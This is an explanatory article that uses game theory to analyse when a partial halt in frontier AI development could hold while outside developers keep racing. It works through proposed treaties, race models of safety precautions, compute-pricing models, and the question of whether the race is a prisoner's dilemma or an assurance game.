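# Game theory of a partial AI halt: when restraint holds while outsiders can keep developing

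## What the models ask, and the game theory they use

In a partial halt in AI development, some of the states or companies that build the most capable AI systems stop making them more capable, while others remain free to continue. Economists and AI governance researchers study such halts with models from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The parties that have stopped form a coalition, and a developer that has not joined them is an outsider. The coalition can keep to its halt and risk the outsider catching up and overtaking it, or it can resume development. The outsider can use the time to catch up, or it can hold back too, because a catastrophe it caused would also harm it. Researchers use these models to work out when holding back is each party's best choice for itself, and for how long.

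### The proposals behind the models

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that sees a serious risk of human extinction from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance in almost every intellectual task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored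 facilities. The halt would last until superintelligence can be built safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues think that an American pause alone would delay superintelligence by only around six months, until the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would probably be undone by the next developer in a couple of years. Their draft therefore offers incentives to states that might stay out, and sanctions if those fail.

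Plan A is a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In their announcement of *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called it a recommendation, not a prediction. They write that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without action by the American and Chinese governments, and in 2040 with it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a timetable of a US–Chinese deal in 2029, a pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and a restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. In *AI 2040*, all AI research is also made public and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, so the leaders deliberately give up much of their lead.

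Heads of AI companies have asked for something milder, called pacing, which means slowing development to a chosen speed without stopping it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for it in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*). Critics answered that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of the leading companies. By the end of the month, Altman said OpenAI was already pacing, "which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

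President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. An order of the same day had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, hence the name. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact of industry self-regulation, with internal controls, outside evaluators and board oversight. It does not limit how fast laboratories develop AI. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled the Accord's effect on competing laboratories and found that it does not slow the race. The audits may lower risk by raising safety effort, but the Accord carries no penalties and each laboratory still gains as much as before from speeding up.

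### One table and four letters

The smallest possible case has two players, the coalition and the outsider, each with two strategies: hold back or race. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for a player, with everything counted, including profit, security and the chance of a catastrophe. Each cell below lists the coalition's payoff first.

| | Outsider holds back | Outsider races |
|---|---|---|
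| **Coalition holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Coalition races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Four letters name the payoffs as a single player sees them. T is what a player gets by racing alone, C what it gets when both hold back, R what it gets when both race, and S what it gets by holding back alone. In this table T = 4, C = 3, R = 2 and S = 1. (Many textbooks use R for the reward of mutual cooperation; in this notation it stands for the race.)

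A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the outsider holds back, the coalition gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If the outsider races, the coalition gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is the coalition's best response in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy. The outsider has the same payoffs, so racing is its dominant strategy too.

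A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The only equilibrium in this game, a prisoner's dilemma, is for both players to race, which gives each a payoff of 2. Both would prefer the 3 they would each get by holding back together, but if both held back, either could raise its own payoff to 4 by racing instead.

Reordering the same four numbers produces quite different games.

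| Game | T | C | R | S | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | race | race | both race |
| Assurance game | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | hold back | race | both hold back; both race |
| Harmony | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | hold back | hold back | both hold back |
| Deadlock | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | race | race | both race |

In the assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, C is higher than T, for instance because winning a dangerous race is worth less than avoiding it. Each player does best to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race if it expects the other to race. If the coalition gives probability p to the outsider holding back, restraint is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to it and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better when p exceeds one half. The general threshold is (R − S) / [(R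 − S) + (C − T)], so the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. If S falls from 1 to −5, making it a disaster to hold back alone, the game is still an assurance game, but the coalition needs to be more than 87.5 per cent sure that the outsider will hold back.

In harmony, restraint is each player's best choice whatever the rival does, so neither needs to trust the other. In deadlock, the opposite case, racing is dominant for both players, so both race. The same happens in a prisoner's dilemma, and an observer can't tell the two games apart by watching the players, because they differ only in how the players value outcomes that don't occur. In the prisoner's dilemma, both prefer mutual restraint (C) to mutual racing (R), so both would gain from an enforceable agreement. In deadlock, both prefer R to C, so inspectors and penalties would not help, since neither side wants a halt.

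Another payoff ordering that matters for a partial halt is chicken, in which T is above C and S is above R. Each player prefers to race if its rival holds back and to hold back if its rival races. In each pure-strategy equilibrium, where neither player randomizes, one races and the other holds back.

Remarks by people in the race sometimes reveal part of their ordering, but seldom all of it. Scher and colleagues cite Musk as indicating that he takes part because superintelligence would come even without him. This implies that he ranks R above S, which is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or deadlock. On the day of the Accord, Trump explained why he did not want much cooperation with China: "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" Rugaber and colleagues report that he also said the race would have a winner and a loser and no "second place". A leader who expects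 to win may well rank R above C. The follower has little reason to agree, so the two players can be in different games, and a single row of the table above will not describe them both.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Whether a halt is stable depends on what the word means, and it has at least three meanings in this setting.

Restraint holds in the weakest sense when mutual restraint is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by racing while the other holds back. This requires only that C be at least as high as T for both. The assurance game meets this test, but mutual racing is also an equilibrium. The same is true in Gan's model of a US–Chinese agreement, where the two countries can sustain a pause with enough monitoring. A halt of this kind can last once it exists, but the payoffs alone do not bring it about or restore it if confidence breaks down.

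A much stronger claim is that mutual restraint is the only equilibrium. If both players have the same payoffs, this requires C to exceed T and S to exceed R, which makes the game harmony. If their payoffs differ, it is enough that restraint is dominant for one player and the other prefers C to T, because the second player can count on the first to restrain itself.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the equilibria depend on how great the danger is. Two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting joint restraint from a tied start at the threshold is not. In a middle range, racing and pacing are both equilibria. When the danger is high, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.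 This last result falls just short of stability in the strong sense, because it compares only two patterns of play and does not rule out all the others.

People may also call a halt stable when the coalition keeps to it although the outsider races. Mutual restraint has failed by then, so C and T no longer enter the coalition's calculation, and it compares S with R. Give the coalition the harmony payoffs and the outsider those of the prisoner's dilemma:

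| | Outsider holds back | Outsider races |
|---|---|---|
| **Coalition holds back** | 4, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Coalition races** | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

The outsider races whatever the coalition does. Given that, the coalition still does better by holding back, with a payoff of 2 rather than 1. The upper right cell is therefore an equilibrium, although the outsider is still racing. Calling a unilateral halt "stable" in this sense means only that the coalition will not regret its choice given what the outsider does. Whether the world is safer depends on how far the outsider can get. The table also leaves out time. A coalition with a six-month lead might prefer S in the first month and R in the sixth.

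### From the table to the models

In the full models, firms choose from a range of speeds instead of two strategies, and they choose many times instead of once. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) at every moment, and a strategy is a rule that gives a speed for every situation. Most of their results concern Markov perfect equilibria, in which the rules depend only on the two firms' current capabilities and the current level of safety, and neither firm gains by switching to another rule from any state onwards. They also consider rules that respond to past conduct. Under these rules, the threat of a future race can itself give firms a reason to hold back now.

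A firm's expected payoff is the sum of its future profits, with later profits counted for less and each weighted by the chance that no disaster has happened by then. The models represent the danger as a hazard, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard H of 0.12, which the formula P = 1 − e<sup>−H</sup> converts to a probability of about 11 per cent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted society's losses.

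The numbers are more doubtful than the logic. Gan's main case assumes that AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe on the way if nobody slows down. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, whose own Plan A the model examines. Gan presents them as a scenario rather than as estimates, treats 75 per cent as the top of a range and also reports a case with 25 per cent. A conclusion such as "the pause holds until a certain month" depends on these figures much more than a conclusion about direction, such as that a shorter time to respond makes cheating more tempting.

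Most of these models have two players, so the outsider must be one of the two, either a signatory that may cheat or a rival that never agreed to anything. Gan's paper on agreements models both cases. In one part, a leading country slows down alone while a follower keeps racing. In another, two countries have agreed to pause, and each can attempt a breakout, a secret advance that violates the deal. Monitoring may deter a signatory from cheating, and catching a breakout in time lets the other signatory restart. A rival that never signed has no promise to break and may be racing openly, so the outcome depends instead on the size of the coalition's lead and its means of slowing the rival down.

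Scher and colleagues expect a third developer outside a US–Chinese deal to undo it within a couple of years. That developer fits neither role well. The US and China would have to agree on how to respond to it, while each wondered whether the other would use it as an excuse to restart development. A model that treats the coalition as one player leaves out this problem.

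## How competition lowers safety precautions

Much of the later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In this model, any number of teams compete to build the first powerful AI, without forming coalitions. The paper calculates how careful the winner would be, and explains why developers who all fear a disaster may still cut back on precautions. The model was not built to study a halt, and it leaves out several things that a halt depends on.

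Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability s, where s is the winner's level of precautions. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hits every team equally.

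A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues use "enmity" for e, the difference in payoff between winning safely and having a rival win safely. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, this gain is small compared with the usual differences in capability between teams, but if μ is 0.5, it exceeds any possible difference.

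### Three states of knowledge

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams are then in the same position and choose the same s. If one of them cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the cut brings a gain of εes/μ. It also has a cost. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now riskier by ε, a loss of ε/n. Gain and loss balance at

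s = μ/(en),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If one team cut s to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise to about 0.51, but its expected payoff would not improve, since 0.51 × 0.49 is just under 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would expect 0.5, twice as much, but either could then get 0.54 by lowering its own s to about 0.82. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each team chooses from a continuous range of safety levels instead of two strategies.

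Now let each team know its own capability x but not the others'. A stronger team has a higher score in equilibrium, so a team wins if all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)<sup>n−1</sup>. Cutting precautions by ε lets it overtake rivals who are slightly more capable. Scores rise with capability at the rate 1 − s′(x), where s′ is the slope of s, so the cut is worth as much as ε/(1 − s′) of extra capability. Setting gain equal to loss and cancelling common terms leaves

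es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′),

and the solution is a straight line:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a ceiling of 1. Weak teams take the fewest precautions. They seldom win, so the added danger seldom matters to them, while every bit of speed improves their odds. With two teams and e = 1, a team of capability 0.8 chooses s = 0.4 and a team of capability 0.2 chooses s = 0.1.

In the last case everyone knows every capability, and the result depends on the lead Δ, the gap between the best team and the runner-up. Say the leader chooses s. The runner-up can win only by going below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of just under s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore add precautions until the two are equal, and no further:

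s = Δ/e,

with the usual ceiling. If e = 0.5 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses 0.6. The runner-up would have to drop below 0.3 to win, and it already expects 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from losing.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the chance of disaster. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues produce these values for e = 1:

| What teams know | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
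|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Their own | 67% | 33% | 1.3% | 83% | 67% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 9.7% | 83% | 67% | 22% |

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

In every case in the table, teams are safest when they don't know their capabilities. Each team then weighs the average case, in which it has a fair chance of winning and would suffer the consequences of its own carelessness. Once teams know their capabilities, some learn that they are in a position where caution doesn't benefit them.

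When the winner takes less than full precautions depends on what the teams know about each other's capabilities. With private information, only a weak winner does so, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 10, both capabilities must be below 2, which happens 4 per cent of the time. With public information, the winner takes less than full precautions when the race is close, which can happen even if both teams are very capable. In the same example, the teams are close enough when they are within 1 of each other, which happens 19 per cent of the time. As μ grows, the risk with n teams falls roughly in proportion to 1/μ<sup>n</sup> in the private case but only to 1/μ in the public case.

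Having no information about capabilities is never more dangerous than having private or public information, but public information can be safer than private information when both e and μ are low. For two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if each knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if both capabilities are public. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the finding by implying that more information always raises the danger. The results also apply to a race decided in a single move. Gan notes that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the race unfolds over time, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

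More teams usually raise the risk. In the no-information case, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from being reckless. In the public case, the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams competing alone. The table shows an exception in the private case at μ = 10, where going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams take risks there and the best of five is rarely weak. Danger also rises with the number of firms in models where firms divide resources between speed and safety, including one by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn that UChicago Harris (2026) summarised.

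### How large a lead pays for full safety

With public information, the leader takes full precautions only if its lead is at least e. Capability and safety share one scale, on which full precautions set a project back by 1, so the lead must be at least a fraction e of the delay they cause. If full precautions delayed a project by twelve months, the leader would need a lead of about six months at e = 0.5 and twelve months at e = 1, when the runner-up would give up all its own precautions to avoid losing.

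Such leads are uncommon unless capabilities vary widely. With n teams, the probability that the best team is ahead by at least e is ((μ − e)/μ)<sup>n</sup>, provided μ is larger than e. When e = 1 and μ = 2, the probability is 25 per cent with two teams and about 3 per cent with five.

When winning brings less advantage over losing, a team needs a smaller lead to choose full safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that the winner will give a share τ of the prize to good causes. Let g measure how bad a team considers those donations, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The pledge then multiplies e by (1 − τ)/(1 − τg). If the winner gives away half the prize and g is 0.4, the effective e and the lead needed for full safety both fall to 62.5 per cent of their old values. If teams see no value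 in the donations (g = 1), the pledge changes nothing. A coalition could use the same mechanism by offering an outsider a share in the benefits of AI, as long as the outsider believes the offer.

### What a halt would add

In this model, some team always builds the AI. Even if every team chooses s = 1, the most capable one finishes and succeeds. The model has no payoff for a world in which nobody builds the AI, so it can't be used to compare that world with a race.

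Suppose the coalition drops out and leaves a single outsider. With no competitor, the outsider has no reason to cut corners, so it chooses s = 1, and the risk of disaster is zero. The coalition gets 1 − e. Taken literally, the model implies that any unopposed developer is perfectly safe. This follows from assuming that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough, and that delay harms a team only by setting it back in the race. Most people who propose a halt reject the first assumption. They want to stop because they think nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe at any speed.

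The model also leaves out time. Capabilities are fixed, so a lead doesn't shrink while the leader waits or grow while a follower is held back. The race ends when the first AI is built, so a losing team can't finish its own a few months later, perhaps with fewer precautions. An outsider might do that during a partial halt.

Disaster is worth 0 to every team, whoever causes it, and no outcome is worth less. Armstrong and colleagues set aside the case where teams hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, which would mean e above 1.

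*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes two of these features. It lets states choose between pausing and racing, and it lets the cost C of a catastrophe exceed the value of a safe victory, which is set at 1. The second change is mostly one of scale, though the paper presents it as a departure from the older model. If a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, shifting and rescaling the payoffs so that a catastrophe is worth 0 and a win 1 gives e = W/(1 + C). When W = 1, a catastrophe four times as bad as a win is good is equivalent to e = 0.2 in the original model. The original model could therefore already represent fear of extinction as a low e. The choice to pause is the more important addition, though the game is still played once and the loser still stops.

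### Luck, and losers who carry on

In the original race the highest score always wins, so the leader takes no safety precautions if two teams are exactly level and both know it. In that case Δ = 0, the leader's safety is Δ/e = 0, and disaster is certain.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states compete, and the probability that state 1 wins is

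e<sup>mk₁</sup>/(e<sup>mk₁</sup> + e<sup>mk₂</sup>),

where k is capability minus safety and the e in this formula is the mathematical constant 2.718. The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time if m = 1 and 99 per cent of the time if m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

Their public-information case has no general formula, but the tied race is easy to work out from their payoffs. Each state wins half the time, a small cut ε in safety raises its chance of winning by εm/4, and winning is worth es more than losing, where e is again the winner's advantage. The gain and loss from cutting safety balance at s = 2/(me), capped at 1. With e = 1, the tied states choose s = 0.2 if m = 10 and s = 0.5 if m = 4. At m = 2 or below, they take full precautions. So the certain disaster in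 a tied race depends on the assumption that the smallest edge decides the outcome.

Decisiveness (m) also determines whether openness improves safety. Rivals who can see each other's capability end up with nearly equal scores, and a little luck reduces the reward for cutting corners most when scores are close. These rivals therefore quickly become more careful as m falls. Rivals who know only their own capability usually have scores that are further apart, so luck affects them less at first. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues (e = 0.9, μ = 1.44), public information is riskier than private information when m is above about 6 and safer when it is below. Complete ignorance is at least as safe as private information at every m.

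The article illustrates the danger of private beliefs with the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the United States, believing it was behind, built up fast. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The article gives one historical case for each combination of small or large gap and private or public information, which is enough to make the mechanism plausible but not to test it.

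An extension of the model is closer to a partial halt because the loser's precautions also affect safety. The winner's s has weight γ in the overall safety level and the loser's has weight 1 − γ, with γ between 0.5 and 1. At γ = 1 only the winner's counts. When γ is lower, part of the benefit of a state's caution goes to its rival, so both take fewer precautions. For two states that don't know their capabilities, with e = 1 and no luck, s falls from μ/2 at γ = 1 to μ/4 at γ = 0.5. At μ = 2 this raises the risk of disaster from zero to 50 per cent, so assuming that the loser stops considerably understated the danger.

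### Laggards that can wait

A developer that is behind can keep learning and deploy later instead of cutting corners or giving up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), includes this option in a model of a race between two states. Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3, and has a fixed chance of moving up in every period. A state can wait, or deploy any version up to its own level. Deploying at the limit of its knowledge is more dangerous than deploying one level below, and at level 3 the danger disappears. More capable versions are more likely to win the race.

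If two states are tied at level 2 and both wait until one has mastered the technology, each has an even chance of winning and an expected loss of e/2. A state that deploys a level 1 version now has a probability q of ending the race and avoiding that expected loss, but also a probability d of causing a disaster, which counts as a loss of 1. Deploying early is better than waiting if qe/2 is greater than d. If d is 1 per cent and q is 12.5 per cent, both states wait only if e is at most 0.16.

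For a laggard at level 1, the same version is the limit of its knowledge and much riskier, with perhaps an 11 per cent chance of disaster. If e is moderate, or the version seldom works, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. If e is high and the version works often enough, the laggard deploys it despite the risk. Catching up would then make the race safer, because the laggard could deploy something equally powerful at less risk. Stafford and colleagues prove that this pattern holds when d is low, the risk at the limit of knowledge is intermediate, and progress is either slow enough or fast enough. They also assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium.

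Safer technology can make disaster more likely in this model. In one example with e = 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk is below about 17 per cent per attempt. Between 17 and 20 per cent, a laggard holds back, and above 20 per cent, a leader also holds back until its rival catches up. A safety improvement that cut the risk per attempt from 22 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster.

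In the draft, a state that waits has stopped deploying AI, but its knowledge grows as fast as before. The draft doesn't model a halt to capability research, which would end that growth for the coalition but not for the outsider.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race by having pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also brought a larger immediate payoff, but they added to the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Participants chose the unsafe move more often after their opponent had done so, and less often when they were ahead. The effect of the opponent's last move was robust across the analyses of 338 participants. The effect of being ahead was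 weaker, and was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). Both findings came from exploratory work after the planned hypotheses had failed, including the hypothesis that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people treat a danger they share with a rival.

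### Cheaper and dearer computing power

In all these models, a developer's resources are given. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers instead buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. This matters for a halt because limits on chips, like those in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, make computing power scarcer and more expensive.

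A developer's performance is p = BX<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup> and its safety is s = AX<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup>p<sup>−θ</sup>, where X<sub>p</sub> and X<sub>s</sub> are the computing power used for each, and A and B measure how productive that computing power is. Safety is expressed as the odds against the developer causing a disaster, so s = 3 means a 75 per cent chance that it doesn't. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance.

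If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by a factor f, its s changes by a factor of f<sup>α−θβ</sup>. With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 2, quadrupling computing power halves s. If s falls from 3 to 1.5, the chance of avoiding disaster drops from 75 to 60 per cent. With θ = 0.5, the same increase in computing power raises s by about 40 per cent. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price of computing power makes the race safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. When θ is lower, the higher price reduces safety work by more than it reduces the danger.

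Subsidizing one developer affects safety by changing the size of its lead. A large enough subsidy makes disaster as unlikely as desired, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can use its cheap computing power for safety. A small subsidy can do harm if it makes the developer more powerful while it still faces competition. When θ is high, a modest subsidy improves safety more if it goes to the more productive developer than if it helps the other one catch up.

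Subsidising the more cautious developer isn't reliably better than subsidising its rival. The less cautious developer may respond to the other's subsidy by cutting more corners than the cautious one would in its place. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the cautious developer is better when only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is far easier to achieve. If their views differ only moderately, either subsidy can be the better choice.

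They solved the model by computer over a range of parameter values, so these results are patterns across those values, not theorems. The model also doesn't let developers leave the race, whereas an outsider facing very expensive chips might give up, as a coalition restricting its supply would hope. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the work, gives lukewarm support to changing prices alone and suggests discounts for developers that pass a safety audit.

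## Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

In most of the race models above, somebody always builds the AI, so these models can't show whether developers would agree not to build it. Opponents of a halt usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone (T) is worth more than mutual restraint (C). Several recent papers argue instead that a large enough danger of catastrophe pushes T below C, which makes the race an assurance game. In both games, racing is the best response to a rival that races, so the dispute is about what a developer would do if its rival held back.

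### The argument that a halt must fail

The argument has four premises:

1. Whoever builds superintelligence first gains an advantage that rivals can never reverse.
2. A developer can break a halt in secret, and others would find out too late to respond.
3. If the rival holds back, racing is better than holding back, because it leads to victory.
4. If the rival races, racing is still better, because holding back leads to defeat.

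The last two premises make racing the dominant strategy, and the first two rule out the usual remedies for a prisoner's dilemma. Players who meet repeatedly can punish cheating later, but not if a decisive victory ends the game or the cheating goes unnoticed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, emphasized this case in 2024. He expected any arms control agreement to be very unstable, since "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.) *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes this passage and a 2026 post by Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments. Ash contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A state can build a nuclear arsenal and never use it, and fear of retaliation keeps its rival from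 striking. But if building superintelligence is itself the decisive act, a state that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that the logic of deterrence works only for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe "well north of 50%".

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, begins with a similar result. The United States and China play a single round in which cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, yet mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation may appear once the model also includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, a shared danger that the pessimistic versions leave out.

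Some opponents of a pause argue without using probabilities. If nobody can estimate the danger or the chance of cheating, they say, a state should choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between what it gets and the best it could have got. Giving up permanent supremacy looks like an enormous regret, so they conclude that the state should race. But a state would also have a regret if it raced alone and caused a catastrophe when its rival would have held back. If that catastrophe can't be ruled out and would be worse than victory would be good, this regret is larger, and the same rule favours holding back.

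### Where one game turns into the other

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, calculated the boundary between the two games for two countries that each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by neglecting precautions. The first country to develop AGI receives A, and the other receives B. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below 0.5. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the added danger.

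Take A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 7 | 5.8 − c |
| **Accelerate** | 8.2 − c | 7 − c |

Against a rival at baseline, accelerating raises the expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 1.2 here, and costs c. If c is 1, accelerating is worth 7.2, more than the 7 from mutual restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 2, accelerating is worth only 6.2, and mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria.

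The danger doesn't change the better choice in the right-hand column, where the rival accelerates. Both payoffs there contain the same c, so accelerating is better by 1.2 whether c is 2 or 2,000. In this model, a greater danger can make restraint possible, but it never removes the equilibrium in which both sides accelerate. Fudenberg and Koh similarly found that racing remains an equilibrium even when safety progresses almost as fast as the maximum speed of development.

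In every cell of the model's table, one country develops AGI, so "baseline" refers to a pace of development, not a halt. A country developing at that pace avoids the cost c. The model therefore supports an agreement to develop AGI carefully more directly than an agreement to stop.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* includes the option of stopping. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it safely, that side gains W and the other loses W. The builder loses control with probability p, in which case both sides lose D. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gain and loss of W cancel out, leaving only the risk of losing D.

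| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −(1 − p)W − pD |
| **Race** | (1 − p)W − pD | −pD |

Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if racing alone is worth no more than 0, which requires

p ≥ W/(W + D).

If a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good (D = W), the threshold is 50 per cent, close to Ash's figure. It falls to 10 per cent if D = 9W and to 1 per cent if D = 99W. The essay considers D = 9W conservative, because a catastrophe would mean a permanent loss of human control and probably extinction.

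The threshold also assumes that a developer racing alone is certain to finish first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on AI chips that could help to enforce an agreement, considers a cheat who might lose. If the chance of catastrophe is at least 10 per cent and victory is worth at most 1.5, the agreement is stable as long as the cheat's chance of winning is below 0.74. These figures fit a scale on which the agreement is worth 1 and defeat or catastrophe is worth 0, since 0.74 × 0.9 × 1.5 is about 1. On that scale, victory adds 0.5 and catastrophe takes away 1, so the essay's formula would require a 33 per cent chance of catastrophe to deter cheating. A 10 per cent chance is enough if the cheat also has roughly a one in four chance of losing. If victory is worth 2, however, cheating at that 10 per cent risk is worthwhile once the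 chance of winning exceeds 0.56.

### How much trust restraint requires

Passing the threshold makes restraint the best response to a rival that is certain to hold back. A real government or company will be less sure. The essay doesn't calculate how sure a developer must be, but the answer follows from its payoffs and the general threshold for an assurance game, (R − S) / [(R − S) + (C − T)], where R is the payoff from a mutual race and S the payoff from holding back alone. Here R − S is (1 − p)W and C − T is pD − (1 − p)W. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is at least as good as racing if

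q ≥ (1 − p)W/(pD).

At p = 20 per cent and D = 9W, the trust needed is 0.8/1.8, or 44 per cent. The table gives the trust needed for other values, with "Race" where even complete trust would not be enough.

| Chance of catastrophe | D = W | D = 3W | D = 9W | D = 99W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | race | race | race | 19% |
| 10% | race | race | 100% | 9% |
| 20% | race | race | 44% | 4% |
| 30% | race | 78% | 26% | 2% |
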